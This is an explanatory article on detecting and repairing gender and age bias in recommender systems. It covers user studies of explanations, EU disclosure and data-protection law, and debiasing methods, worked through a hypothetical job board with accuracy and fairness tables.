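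When an explanation openly named gender, people followed the bias more closely in the loan study but pushed back against it in the biography study. One possible reason is that gender was a single bar among several in the loan charts, so people could find other grounds for the same prediction. In the biographies, every highlighted word was gendered, which left little else to justify the recommendation. Participants could also judge a biography for themselves more easily than whether a stranger would repay a loan. Neither study tested whether these differences caused the opposite results, so an auditor can't assume that naming gender will push decisions in a particular direction.

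Age may provoke a weaker reaction than gender. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw a defendant's race, sex or age and judged the fairness of a prediction about whether the defendant would reoffend. Participants who mentioned race or sex often said that it made no difference to their judgment. Among those who mentioned age, the largest group called the prediction fair and gave age as part of the reason. Attitudes to age in criminal justice may not carry over to job or film recommendations, but an explanation that names age may not alert people to a problem as one that names gender can.

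### From judging strangers to browsing

In both main experiments, participants used a decision aid to judge other people. They saw men and women one after another and could overrule the model. Someone browsing a job board judges only the suggestions made to them. Knowing their own tastes helps them spot a poor match, but they never see what the board shows anyone else.

People probably also have trouble noticing proxies in explanations of recommendations, and a user who sees only their own may have more trouble. A woman who reads that the board ranked a job low because of her career break has no reason to think of gender unless she knows that women on the board are four times as likely as men to have had one. In the loan study, even people who compared ten applicants did not make that kind of connection from the charts.

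It is less clear whether explanations would make people who are browsing accept biased recommendations more readily, because they lose nothing by ignoring a suggestion and aren't deciding for someone else. The experiments also could not show one limit of explanations. Recommenders usually explain only the items they display, so the 70% of women on the job board who never see the engineering job will not see an explanation of it.

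People seem to dislike learning that a recommender used demographic data about them. In experiments with a fictional audio-streaming app, people were less willing to accept recommendations they believed were based on data such as age, gender and location than ones based on their own past behaviour. They also found the use of demographic data less acceptable and felt that it threatened their individuality. Students reacted similarly when an AI picked a flavour of chewing gum that they could take home.

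People may dislike a recommender's use of gender and still like what it recommends. *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021) compared a recommender of college subjects that took account of gender with a version adjusted to remove gender bias. Participants said whether they would consider each of the top three suggestions as a future career. Each answer scored 1 for yes, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for no. The version that used gender averaged 0.372 and the adjusted one 0.279, although the two had been equally accurate in tests on existing data.

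That result doesn't prove that users want gendered suggestions, though a platform could cite it that way. People may find a career plausible because they have seen others of their own gender in it, so their acceptance is ambiguous in the same way as the job board's searches. The participants also rated the subjects, not the data used to choose them. Someone might accept a suggestion of nursing and still object on learning that it appeared because she is a woman.

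Interviews give some idea of what people want to be told. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 American students aged 18 to 32, half of them studying computing or a related field. The interviews used the microlending site Kiva as an example and covered fairness to the people whose products or requests a system recommends, not the use of the students' own gender or age.

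Many of the students understood roughly how collaborative filtering works. Few had considered that a recommender might treat sellers or borrowers unfairly, though many thought it important once the interviewer raised it. Most wanted the platform to publish its fairness goals, some on one general page and others in a short, plain sentence on each recommendation. One called silent adjustments "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted to be told about a change and given a choice. Thirty students can't represent recommender users in general, but their comments suggest that a platform may meet resistance if users discover that it corrects for gender without telling them.

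Researchers also know little about whether explanations affect men and women, or old and young people, differently. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveys 124 papers from 2017 to 2022 that tested recommender explanations on people. The papers cover 158 user studies, of which 114 recorded the participants' ages and 105 their gender, but very few used this information. The survey's text counts six papers that checked whether the effect of an explanation varied with gender, while its main table lists eight. For age, the table lists four studies. Some tests found that explanations increased trust or perceived transparency by different amounts for men and women, but Wardatzky and colleagues consider the evidence too sparse for firm conclusions.

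Participants in these studies were also a narrow group. Most studies reported an average age between 20 and 40, and few included minors. Of the 7,646 participants whose country the survey could establish, 3,381 lived in the United States. A platform can't infer from them how a teenager or a seventy-year-old will interpret a notice that mentions age. In the loan experiment, the participants' own gender made no reliable difference, though men accepted slightly fewer women applicants.

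### What European platforms must disclose

The European Union already requires online platforms to explain their recommendations. Under Article 27 of the 2022 Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, a platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommenders in plain language in its terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. It must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 26 goes further for advertisements, requiring that each user can get meaningful information, directly from the advertisement, about the main parameters that determined who would see it. Small companies are largely exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means evaluating people automatically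 from their personal data.

The Act also bans platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling based on special category data, such as religion, health or ethnic origin, and from showing advertisements based on any profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. These bans do not cover gender or the age of adults, though discrimination law may still forbid platforms to use them for job advertisements, as in the cases against Meta.

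The ban on special category data can extend to proxies. LinkedIn used to let advertisers target members of particular LinkedIn groups, and group membership can reveal a person's religion or politics. Global Witness and other organisations complained, and the European Commission asked LinkedIn for information. In June 2024 the company switched off this targeting in the EU.

The required disclosure of a recommender's main parameters reveals much less about proxies. Suppose the job board chose its main parameters by their average effect on users' scores. It would list engineering searches first and might leave out gender as a minor factor, although gender accounts for most of the gap between women and men in who sees the job. Users would learn what drives their own recommendations without learning why women and men see different ones.

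If the board used the gender-blind rule, it could name only searches and career breaks and still be truthful. Article 27 does not require it to add that four in five of its users with a career break are women. Its users would then be in much the same position as the participants in the loan study who saw a university but not its link to gender. A board that did not record gender could not calculate the four-in-five figure, and data-protection rules may restrict it from collecting gender data.

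An explanation that only names gender does not tell users whether it raises or lowers their scores. The actual board takes 0.10 from women's scores and the version with a bonus adds 0.12, but both could show users the same line, that gender affects their recommendations. Someone who objects to any use of gender would reject both equally. However, Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed their minds after learning that hiding a sensitive attribute from a model can leave disadvantaged groups worse off. A notice could use the shares from the previous methods to give the direction and size of the effect for each group, but the Act does not require this.

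Outsiders can learn more from the public advertisement archives that Article 39 requires the largest platforms to keep. Each entry must show whether the advertiser aimed at particular groups, which parameters it used to include or exclude people, and how many people the advertisement reached. If an advertiser targeted no particular group, as Global Witness did with its mechanic and preschool jobs, the targeting fields would contain nothing about gender. Meta's archive also breaks down the audience of advertisements shown in the EU by age and gender, so a campaigner can see that an audience was mostly male without paying for a test. She would still need access to the delivery system to find out what caused the skew.

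## Adjusting the recommender and counting the cost

Once an auditor knows where a gap between groups comes from, the designer can decide what to change. If the gap comes from using the attribute as an input, the designer can remove that input. If it comes from proxies and past behaviour, the designer has to change the embeddings, the training data or the final list of recommendations. Each change reduces accuracy somewhat, or appears to, and most require the designer to know at least some users' gender.

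### When the attribute is an input

The simplest adjustment is to delete the gender column and retrain the model. This needs no gender data, and it can leave recommendation quality intact, as it did on the larger of Slokom and colleagues' film datasets.

However, retraining without gender moves part of its effect onto the proxies. On the job board, this left a gap of 0.135. The designer can avoid this by keeping gender during training and then giving every user the same value for it, such as the average of 0.5, when the system makes recommendations. This reduces the gap on the job board to 0.12. The designer needs to know the gender of users in the training data but not of later users.

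Neither version removes what career breaks and searches contribute to the gap. If the explanation attributes most of the gap to such features, the designer needs one of the methods below.

### Hiding the attribute in the embeddings

Adversarial training sets a classifier against the recommender. The classifier tries to guess each user's gender from their embedding, while the recommender adjusts the embeddings to make the guess fail without spoiling its recommendations. In the form used by Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, the core of the objective is

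min over embeddings, max over classifier: L_rec + λ·L_fair, with L_fair = −Σ BCE(D(e_u), a_u).

L_rec is the recommender's usual error, e_u is the embedding of user u, a_u is the user's gender and D is the classifier. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct gender. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.69 when it is 0.5. Training alternates between updating the classifier to increase L_fair and updating the embeddings to decrease it. A larger λ hides gender more thoroughly and usually reduces accuracy more.

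This procedure aims at guesses about gender, whereas an auditor usually cares about a gap in recommendations. Chen and colleagues connect the two. Take the best possible classifier, add the share of men it recognises to the share of women it recognises, and subtract 1. No yes-or-no recommendation based on the same embeddings can have a larger gap than that. On the job board, someone who guesses "man" for everyone who saw the engineering job is right about 95% of men and 70% of women, and 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 is exactly the display gap of 0.65. (The published inequality omits the "minus 1", which makes it true of any recommender whatsoever, but the proof supports the stronger version.)

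The guarantee holds only for the best possible classifier, but training uses a small network. A recommender trained to hide gender can therefore still reveal it, and Zhang and Liu's attack recovered gender from one.

### Thinning out the data

Sometimes the explanation identifies particular records, as in the experiments that deleted ratings to close a gap. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a repair method called FairDDA, which works with LightGCN, one of the graph-based recommenders from those experiments.

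FairDDA keeps two sets of embeddings, one trained purely for accuracy and one trained to be independent of gender. For each film a user has watched, it checks how the film scores relative to the user's other films under each set. A film that does worse in the gender-independent version probably owed part of its score to gender. FairDDA keeps that record with probability

exp(relative score without gender − relative score with it),

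capped at 1. A film whose relative score drops by 0.3 therefore stays in the data 74% of the time. The method also adjusts positions in the embedding that resemble those of a third model, trained to predict gender, and penalises any remaining statistical dependence on that model.

The table gives results for ten-item lists. The "list difference" compares how often each item appears in men's and women's lists, and is 0 when the frequencies match.

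| Method | nDCG, MovieLens 1M | List difference | nDCG, LastFM | List difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, no repair | 0.202 | 0.292 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| Adversarial training | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| Adding invented interactions | 0.187 | 0.264 | 0.170 | 0.229 |
| FairDDA | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.102 |

Adversarial training halved the list difference and reduced accuracy by 3% to 4%. FairDDA reduced the list difference by 60% or more and improved accuracy. But FairDDA also uses contrastive learning, which trains the embeddings from the full data and the thinned data to agree, and Xu and colleagues credit this step for the improvement. Plain LightGCN doesn't use contrastive learning, and might have gained as much or more from it without any fairness repair. The effect of the repair on accuracy is the difference between FairDDA and LightGCN with contrastive learning,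 but that baseline is missing.

### Projecting the attribute out

Projection removes gender by algebra. The designer trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the embedding h. The classifier's weights w form a direction in the space of embeddings, and the repaired embedding is

h* = h − (h·w / w·w) w,

which has nothing left along that direction. The designer then trains another classifier on what remains and repeats the step until the classifiers fail.

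Suppose the job board's embeddings have two numbers each, and the gender direction lies along the first. A user at (0.9, −0.4) scores 0.37 for the engineering job at (0.5, 0.2) and −0.43 for the teaching job at (−0.3, 0.4). Projection moves the user to (0, −0.4), and the scores become −0.08 and −0.16. Engineering still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 0.80 to 0.08. The first number also held the user's own interest in engineering, so projection removes that interest along with the gender information.

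*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* applies this to Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model fine-tuned to pick the next film from 100 candidates. A linear classifier misses patterns that depend on combinations of numbers, so the method first adds 4,096 features, each the cosine of a random mixture of the original numbers, and projects in the larger space. It then keeps only the block of the projection matrix that acts on the original numbers. This block is not generally a projection itself, so the algebra no longer guarantees that the signal is gone, and only testing can show whether it is.

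Leakage in these tests is the distance between a classifier's AUC and the 0.5 of random guessing. Before any adjustment, leakage for gender on MovieLens 1M was 21.9 points, and the model ranked the right film first 58.0% of the time. Removing gender alone cut leakage to 0.9 points but lowered that rate to 39.7%. Removing gender, age and occupation together left an average leakage of 0.17 points, and the rate was 56.1%.

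It seems odd that hiding three attributes lowers accuracy by 2 points when hiding one lowers it by 18. The likely reason is a second stage, designed for several attributes at once, in which small trainable add-ons control how strongly to remove each attribute and restore information that helps the recommendations. If so, this repair stage matters more to accuracy than the projection does. The researchers describe the result for gender alone as a gain, which is true relative to a rival fairness method that reached 26.8%, but it is a large loss relative to the unadjusted model.

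### A correction that explains itself

Adversarial training and projection make gender harder to guess, but they don't show a designer what the system has stopped doing. Melchiorre, Masoudian and colleagues avoid this problem in *Modular Debiasing of Latent User Representations in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* by starting with an interpretable model. It describes each user by their similarity to a set of typical users, called prototypes, learned from the data (42 for MovieLens 1M). The films most closely associated with a prototype show what taste it represents.

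The researchers freeze this model and learn one extra number per user per prototype:

ũ = u ⊙ ω,

where u is the user's list of similarities, ω is the list of weights and ⊙ multiplies them position by position. A weight below 1 weakens a pattern and a weight above 1 strengthens it. Training looks for weights that keep the recommendations accurate while making gender, or in a separate set of weights age, hard to guess.

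The weights also help explain the repair. For women, they weakened on average the prototypes that women resembled most, including one whose films are *An Affair to Remember* and *Gone with the Wind*, and strengthened those that women resembled least, such as one built around *Aliens* and *The Terminator*. For men they did the reverse, weakening a prototype with *Star Wars* and strengthening one with *Charade*. Before the repair, ranking the prototypes by their similarity to the average man and to the average woman gave orders with a rank correlation of −0.40, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. Afterwards the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.80.

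The adjustment kept five of the films in one woman's top ten, including *The Wizard of Oz* and *Big*. It replaced *Ever After*, *Clueless*, *Misery*, *The Lion King* and *Star Trek: First Contact* with *Terminator 2*, *Alien*, *The Usual Suspects*, *Blade Runner* and *Twelve Monkeys*. Melchiorre and colleagues report that the new list matched her later choices better, but a single example can't show that this is typical.

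On average, the adjustment reduced recommendation quality only slightly, with nDCG@10 falling from 0.0625 to between 0.0618 and 0.0620. A classifier's balanced accuracy in predicting gender (the average of its accuracy on men and on women) fell from 0.789 to 0.542. By the rule above, the largest possible gap in a recommendation based on these numbers would fall from 58 points to 8, if no better classifier exists. For age, balanced accuracy fell from 0.465 to 0.232, where guessing among the seven groups gives 0.14.

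A weak adjustment can have the opposite of its intended effect. On a music dataset, the mildest setting for age raised the classifier's balanced accuracy from 0.581 to 0.639, presumably because the weights picked up more information about age while improving the recommendations.

The weights stay separate from the model, so a user could switch them off. This partly answers the objection that a woman who loves romances should not lose them to improve a statistic. But the weights show only what changed, and the study's main results don't measure whether women as a group were better served.

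### Blocking only the unfair routes

All the methods so far treat every trace of the attribute alike. Path-specific correction needs a judgment about which routes are unfair, and then removes only those. Zhu and colleagues cannot list the routes in a recommender one by one, so they learn them from users' reports of unfair recommendations:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and sensitive attributes and estimates two lists of numbers, one for fair influences and one for unfair ones.
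2. Training makes the two lists together reproduce the user's history, and makes the unfair list alone predict the items that the user reported.
3. A second network tries to work out the unfair list from the fair one and the user's attributes. The first network learns to defeat it, which keeps unfair influences from leaking into the fair list.
4. The designer discards the unfair list and trains a new recommender on the fair one.

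Only about 30% of users had reported anything. For the rest, the network estimates the unfair list from their history and attributes, using what it learned from the users who had reported.

The most relevant test used LinkedIn job advertisements, with 8,896 users and 5,931 jobs, and treated age, gender and education as sensitive attributes. To protect privacy, Zhu and colleagues generated artificial records from a model of the real ones. They counted a job as unfair if the user had dismissed it, and measured how often dismissed jobs appeared in the top ten.

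| Treatment of the attributes | nDCG@100 | Hit rate for dismissed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Used as inputs | 0.304 | 0.072 |
| Left out | 0.255 | 0.070 |
| Hidden by adversarial training | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Unfair routes blocked | 0.299 | 0.065 |

Leaving out the attributes reduced accuracy by 16% and changed the hit rate by less than it varied between random splits of the data. Adversarial training reduced the hit rate most, but it also reduced accuracy by 22%. The path-specific method reduced the hit rate by a little over half as much, and accuracy by 2%. A less accurate model might also recommend fewer dismissed jobs, so Zhu and colleagues stopped training the first version early, when its accuracy was about the same as the path-specific method's. Its hit rate was still 0.071.

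The result depends on what a dismissal means. People can dismiss a job for reasons unrelated to discrimination, such as distance or having just found another job. Education is also a normal job qualification, which helps explain why hiding it made the recommendations so much worse. The method suits a platform that asks users directly whether a recommendation was unfair. It requires each user's attributes whenever it makes recommendations.

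### Changing the list, or the level, afterwards

If nobody can retrain the model, a second program can re-rank its output. The job board could show the engineering job to men who score at least 0.46 and women who score at least 0.40. Every man who sees the job now would still see it, and so would 72% of women. Of every 100 women, 28 score 0.20, and the board would also have to show the job to 23 of them to match the 95% of men who see it. This method needs only the scores and each user's gender, but it treats men and women differently, which can be illegal. American law, for instance, forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests.

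Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method that re-ranks recommendations by optimisation, choosing the items in each list subject to a fairness requirement. Zhu and colleagues tried a cruder version on LinkedIn, removing jobs that users with similar attributes had dismissed, but the hit rate for dismissed jobs only fell from 0.072 to 0.071. Re-ranking also can't restore an item that the retrieval stage has already dropped.

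Most of the other methods fix the balance between fairness and accuracy during training, so a platform that wants a different balance has to train again. Chen and colleagues' system, Cofair, trains once for five levels of fairness. Each user has one embedding shared across the levels and a small add-on for each level, and the operator chooses a level when the system is running. Training also applies a penalty when a user's gender becomes easier to guess at a stricter level. The researchers describe this as a guarantee, but training balances the penalty against other aims, so this may still happen for some users.

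| Level | nDCG@10 | List difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2015 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.1996 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.1980 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 0.1987 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 0.1913 | 0.189 |

Going from level 1 to level 4 reduced the list difference by 25% and accuracy by 1.4%. The final step reduced the list difference by another 6% and accuracy by 3.7%. An operator who can compare the levels has good reason to stop at level 4, which training only the strictest version would not have shown. On MovieLens 1M with a simple factorization model, Cofair takes about 36 seconds to produce five levels, while the fastest of four rivals takes 135 seconds. These times are calculated by multiplying the reported number of training rounds by the time per round.

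### The price on the job board

The job board lets us compare repairs exactly. Suppose the original scores correctly measure how well each user suits the engineering job. The error a repair introduces is then the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the new and original scores.

| Repair | Gap in average score | Cost | Men who see the job | Women who see the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
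| None | 0.22 | 0 | 95% | 30% |
| Refit without gender | 0.135 | 0.0021 | 50% | 30% |
| Fix gender at its average | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 50% | 30% |
| Fix gender and career break at their averages | 0.06 | 0.0130 | 50% | 30% |
| Shift both groups to a common mean | 0 | 0.0121 | 50% | 72% |

The last repair subtracts 0.11 from every man's score and adds 0.11 to every woman's, so the mean squared change in scores is 0.11² = 0.0121. No other way of equalising the average scores has a smaller mean squared change, because this one leaves the differences within each group alone. It even changes scores less than holding gender and career breaks constant, which leaves a gap of 0.06 and discards the board's information about individual breaks. But it works only if the board knows each user's gender.

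The repairs look worse on the display figures. The three in the middle of the table all reduce the display gap from 65 points to 20, but they do so by no longer showing the job to 45% of men, and no more women see it. Shifting the groups closes the gap in average scores but opens a display gap of 22 points in favour of women. A designer who cares about who sees the job has to tune the repair to the display gap.

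### Whether the loss is real

The comparison so far assumes that the original scores were right. If the 0.10 deduction for women instead reflects past discrimination, and the scores are otherwise correct, the board's original rule has an error of 0.0050 because every woman's score is too low by 0.10. Refitting without gender reduces the error to 0.0029, and fixing gender at its average reduces it to 0.0025. Shifting the groups raises it to 0.0061, and fixing both features raises it to 0.0100. Dropping the deduction eliminates the error, and no man loses the job.

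The same doubt applies to the accuracy figures in published experiments, because nDCG measures how well a system predicts past clicks. If an earlier recommender seldom showed engineering jobs to women, their clicks include few engineering jobs. A repaired system then gets a lower score for recommending one to a woman who would have applied. This may account for some of the 22% that adversarial training lost on LinkedIn.

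Dismissing every loss this way would be just as wrong. A listener who gets worse music after the recommender is adjusted has lost something, and a designer can't tell from old clicks whether a loss is real. The best evidence would come from a trial on live users, or from showing some items at random.

### Who bears the cost

Critics use the term "levelling down" for repairs that achieve parity by making the better-served group worse off. The three middle repairs on the job board do this, as did the experiments that narrowed the gap between men and women on MovieLens by deleting interactions.

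The usual measures don't distinguish between improving recommendations for one group and worsening them for another. Suppose the job board raised every woman's score by 0.22 and left men's scores alone. The gap in average scores would be zero, nobody would stop seeing the job, and the share of women who see it would rise to 72%. Yet the mean squared error would be 0.0242, twice that of shifting both groups, because the formula counts a woman's gain as an error just as it counts a man's loss. Similarly, the list difference can fall because women's lists improved or because men's got worse. The main tables from Xu and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues report accuracy for all users together. A designer should check accuracy separately for each group, before and after the adjustment.

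Small groups can do badly even when an adjustment meets its target. One of the two techniques that Melchiorre and colleagues use handles only two groups at a time, so for age it compares the largest group, 25–34, with everyone else. On MovieLens 1M, the second group includes both 222 users under 18 and 379 of the oldest users. The adjustment could match that group's average to the 25–34 group's while results for the youngest and oldest users still differ widely.

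Overlapping groups raise a similar problem. A job board with equal numbers of younger and older men and women might show a job to 80% of younger men, 40% of older men, 40% of younger women and 80% of older women. The average would be 60% for men, women, younger users and older users alike. A repair that checked gender and age separately would change nothing, even though older men and younger women see the job half as often as the other two groups.

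Outsiders can also manipulate methods that rely on declared gender. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) designed an attack that adds fake users with chosen genders and viewing histories to make a recommender less fair.

### The data an audit needs

A platform that never records gender avoids some privacy risks, but it cannot find out whether it treats men and women differently. Refitting the model without gender requires no gender data. Adversarial training and projection require it for the users in the training data, while path-specific correction, separate cut-offs and shifting the groups require it for everyone the system serves.

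The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a platform record gender and age for an audit if it has a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and collects no more than it needs. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which includes ethnicity but not gender or age, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act added an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) examines that version and the underlying conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, moved the exception to a new Article 4a.

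The new article extends the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. A film or music service can therefore use it too. The European Commission wanted to let companies process the data wherever "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary". For high-risk systems, one of the conditions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A one-off audit of a sample seems easier to defend under such a test than a repair that looks up every user's ethnicity for every recommendation.

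The exception does little for an audit of gender or age. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of special categories, which doesn't include gender or age, so both stay under the ordinary rules. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this definition. A job board that targets advertisements is a high-risk system under the Act, but most of the duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed their deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

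The GDPR may also change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) outlines the Commission's November 2025 package, which would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. In September 2026, the Irish Times article *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) described further changes to EU data law as still at the proposal stage and reported campaigners' warnings that they put AI companies' interests above citizens' rights.

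A platform can limit how much sensitive data it holds by asking a sample of users to volunteer it for use only in the audit. About 770 men and 770 women are enough to measure a display gap to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to take part. Comparing the volunteers' activity and recommendations with everyone else's would show some of these differences. Measuring gaps for smaller groups, such as older women from an ethnic minority, would take a much larger sample, because they may be only a handful of the 1,540.
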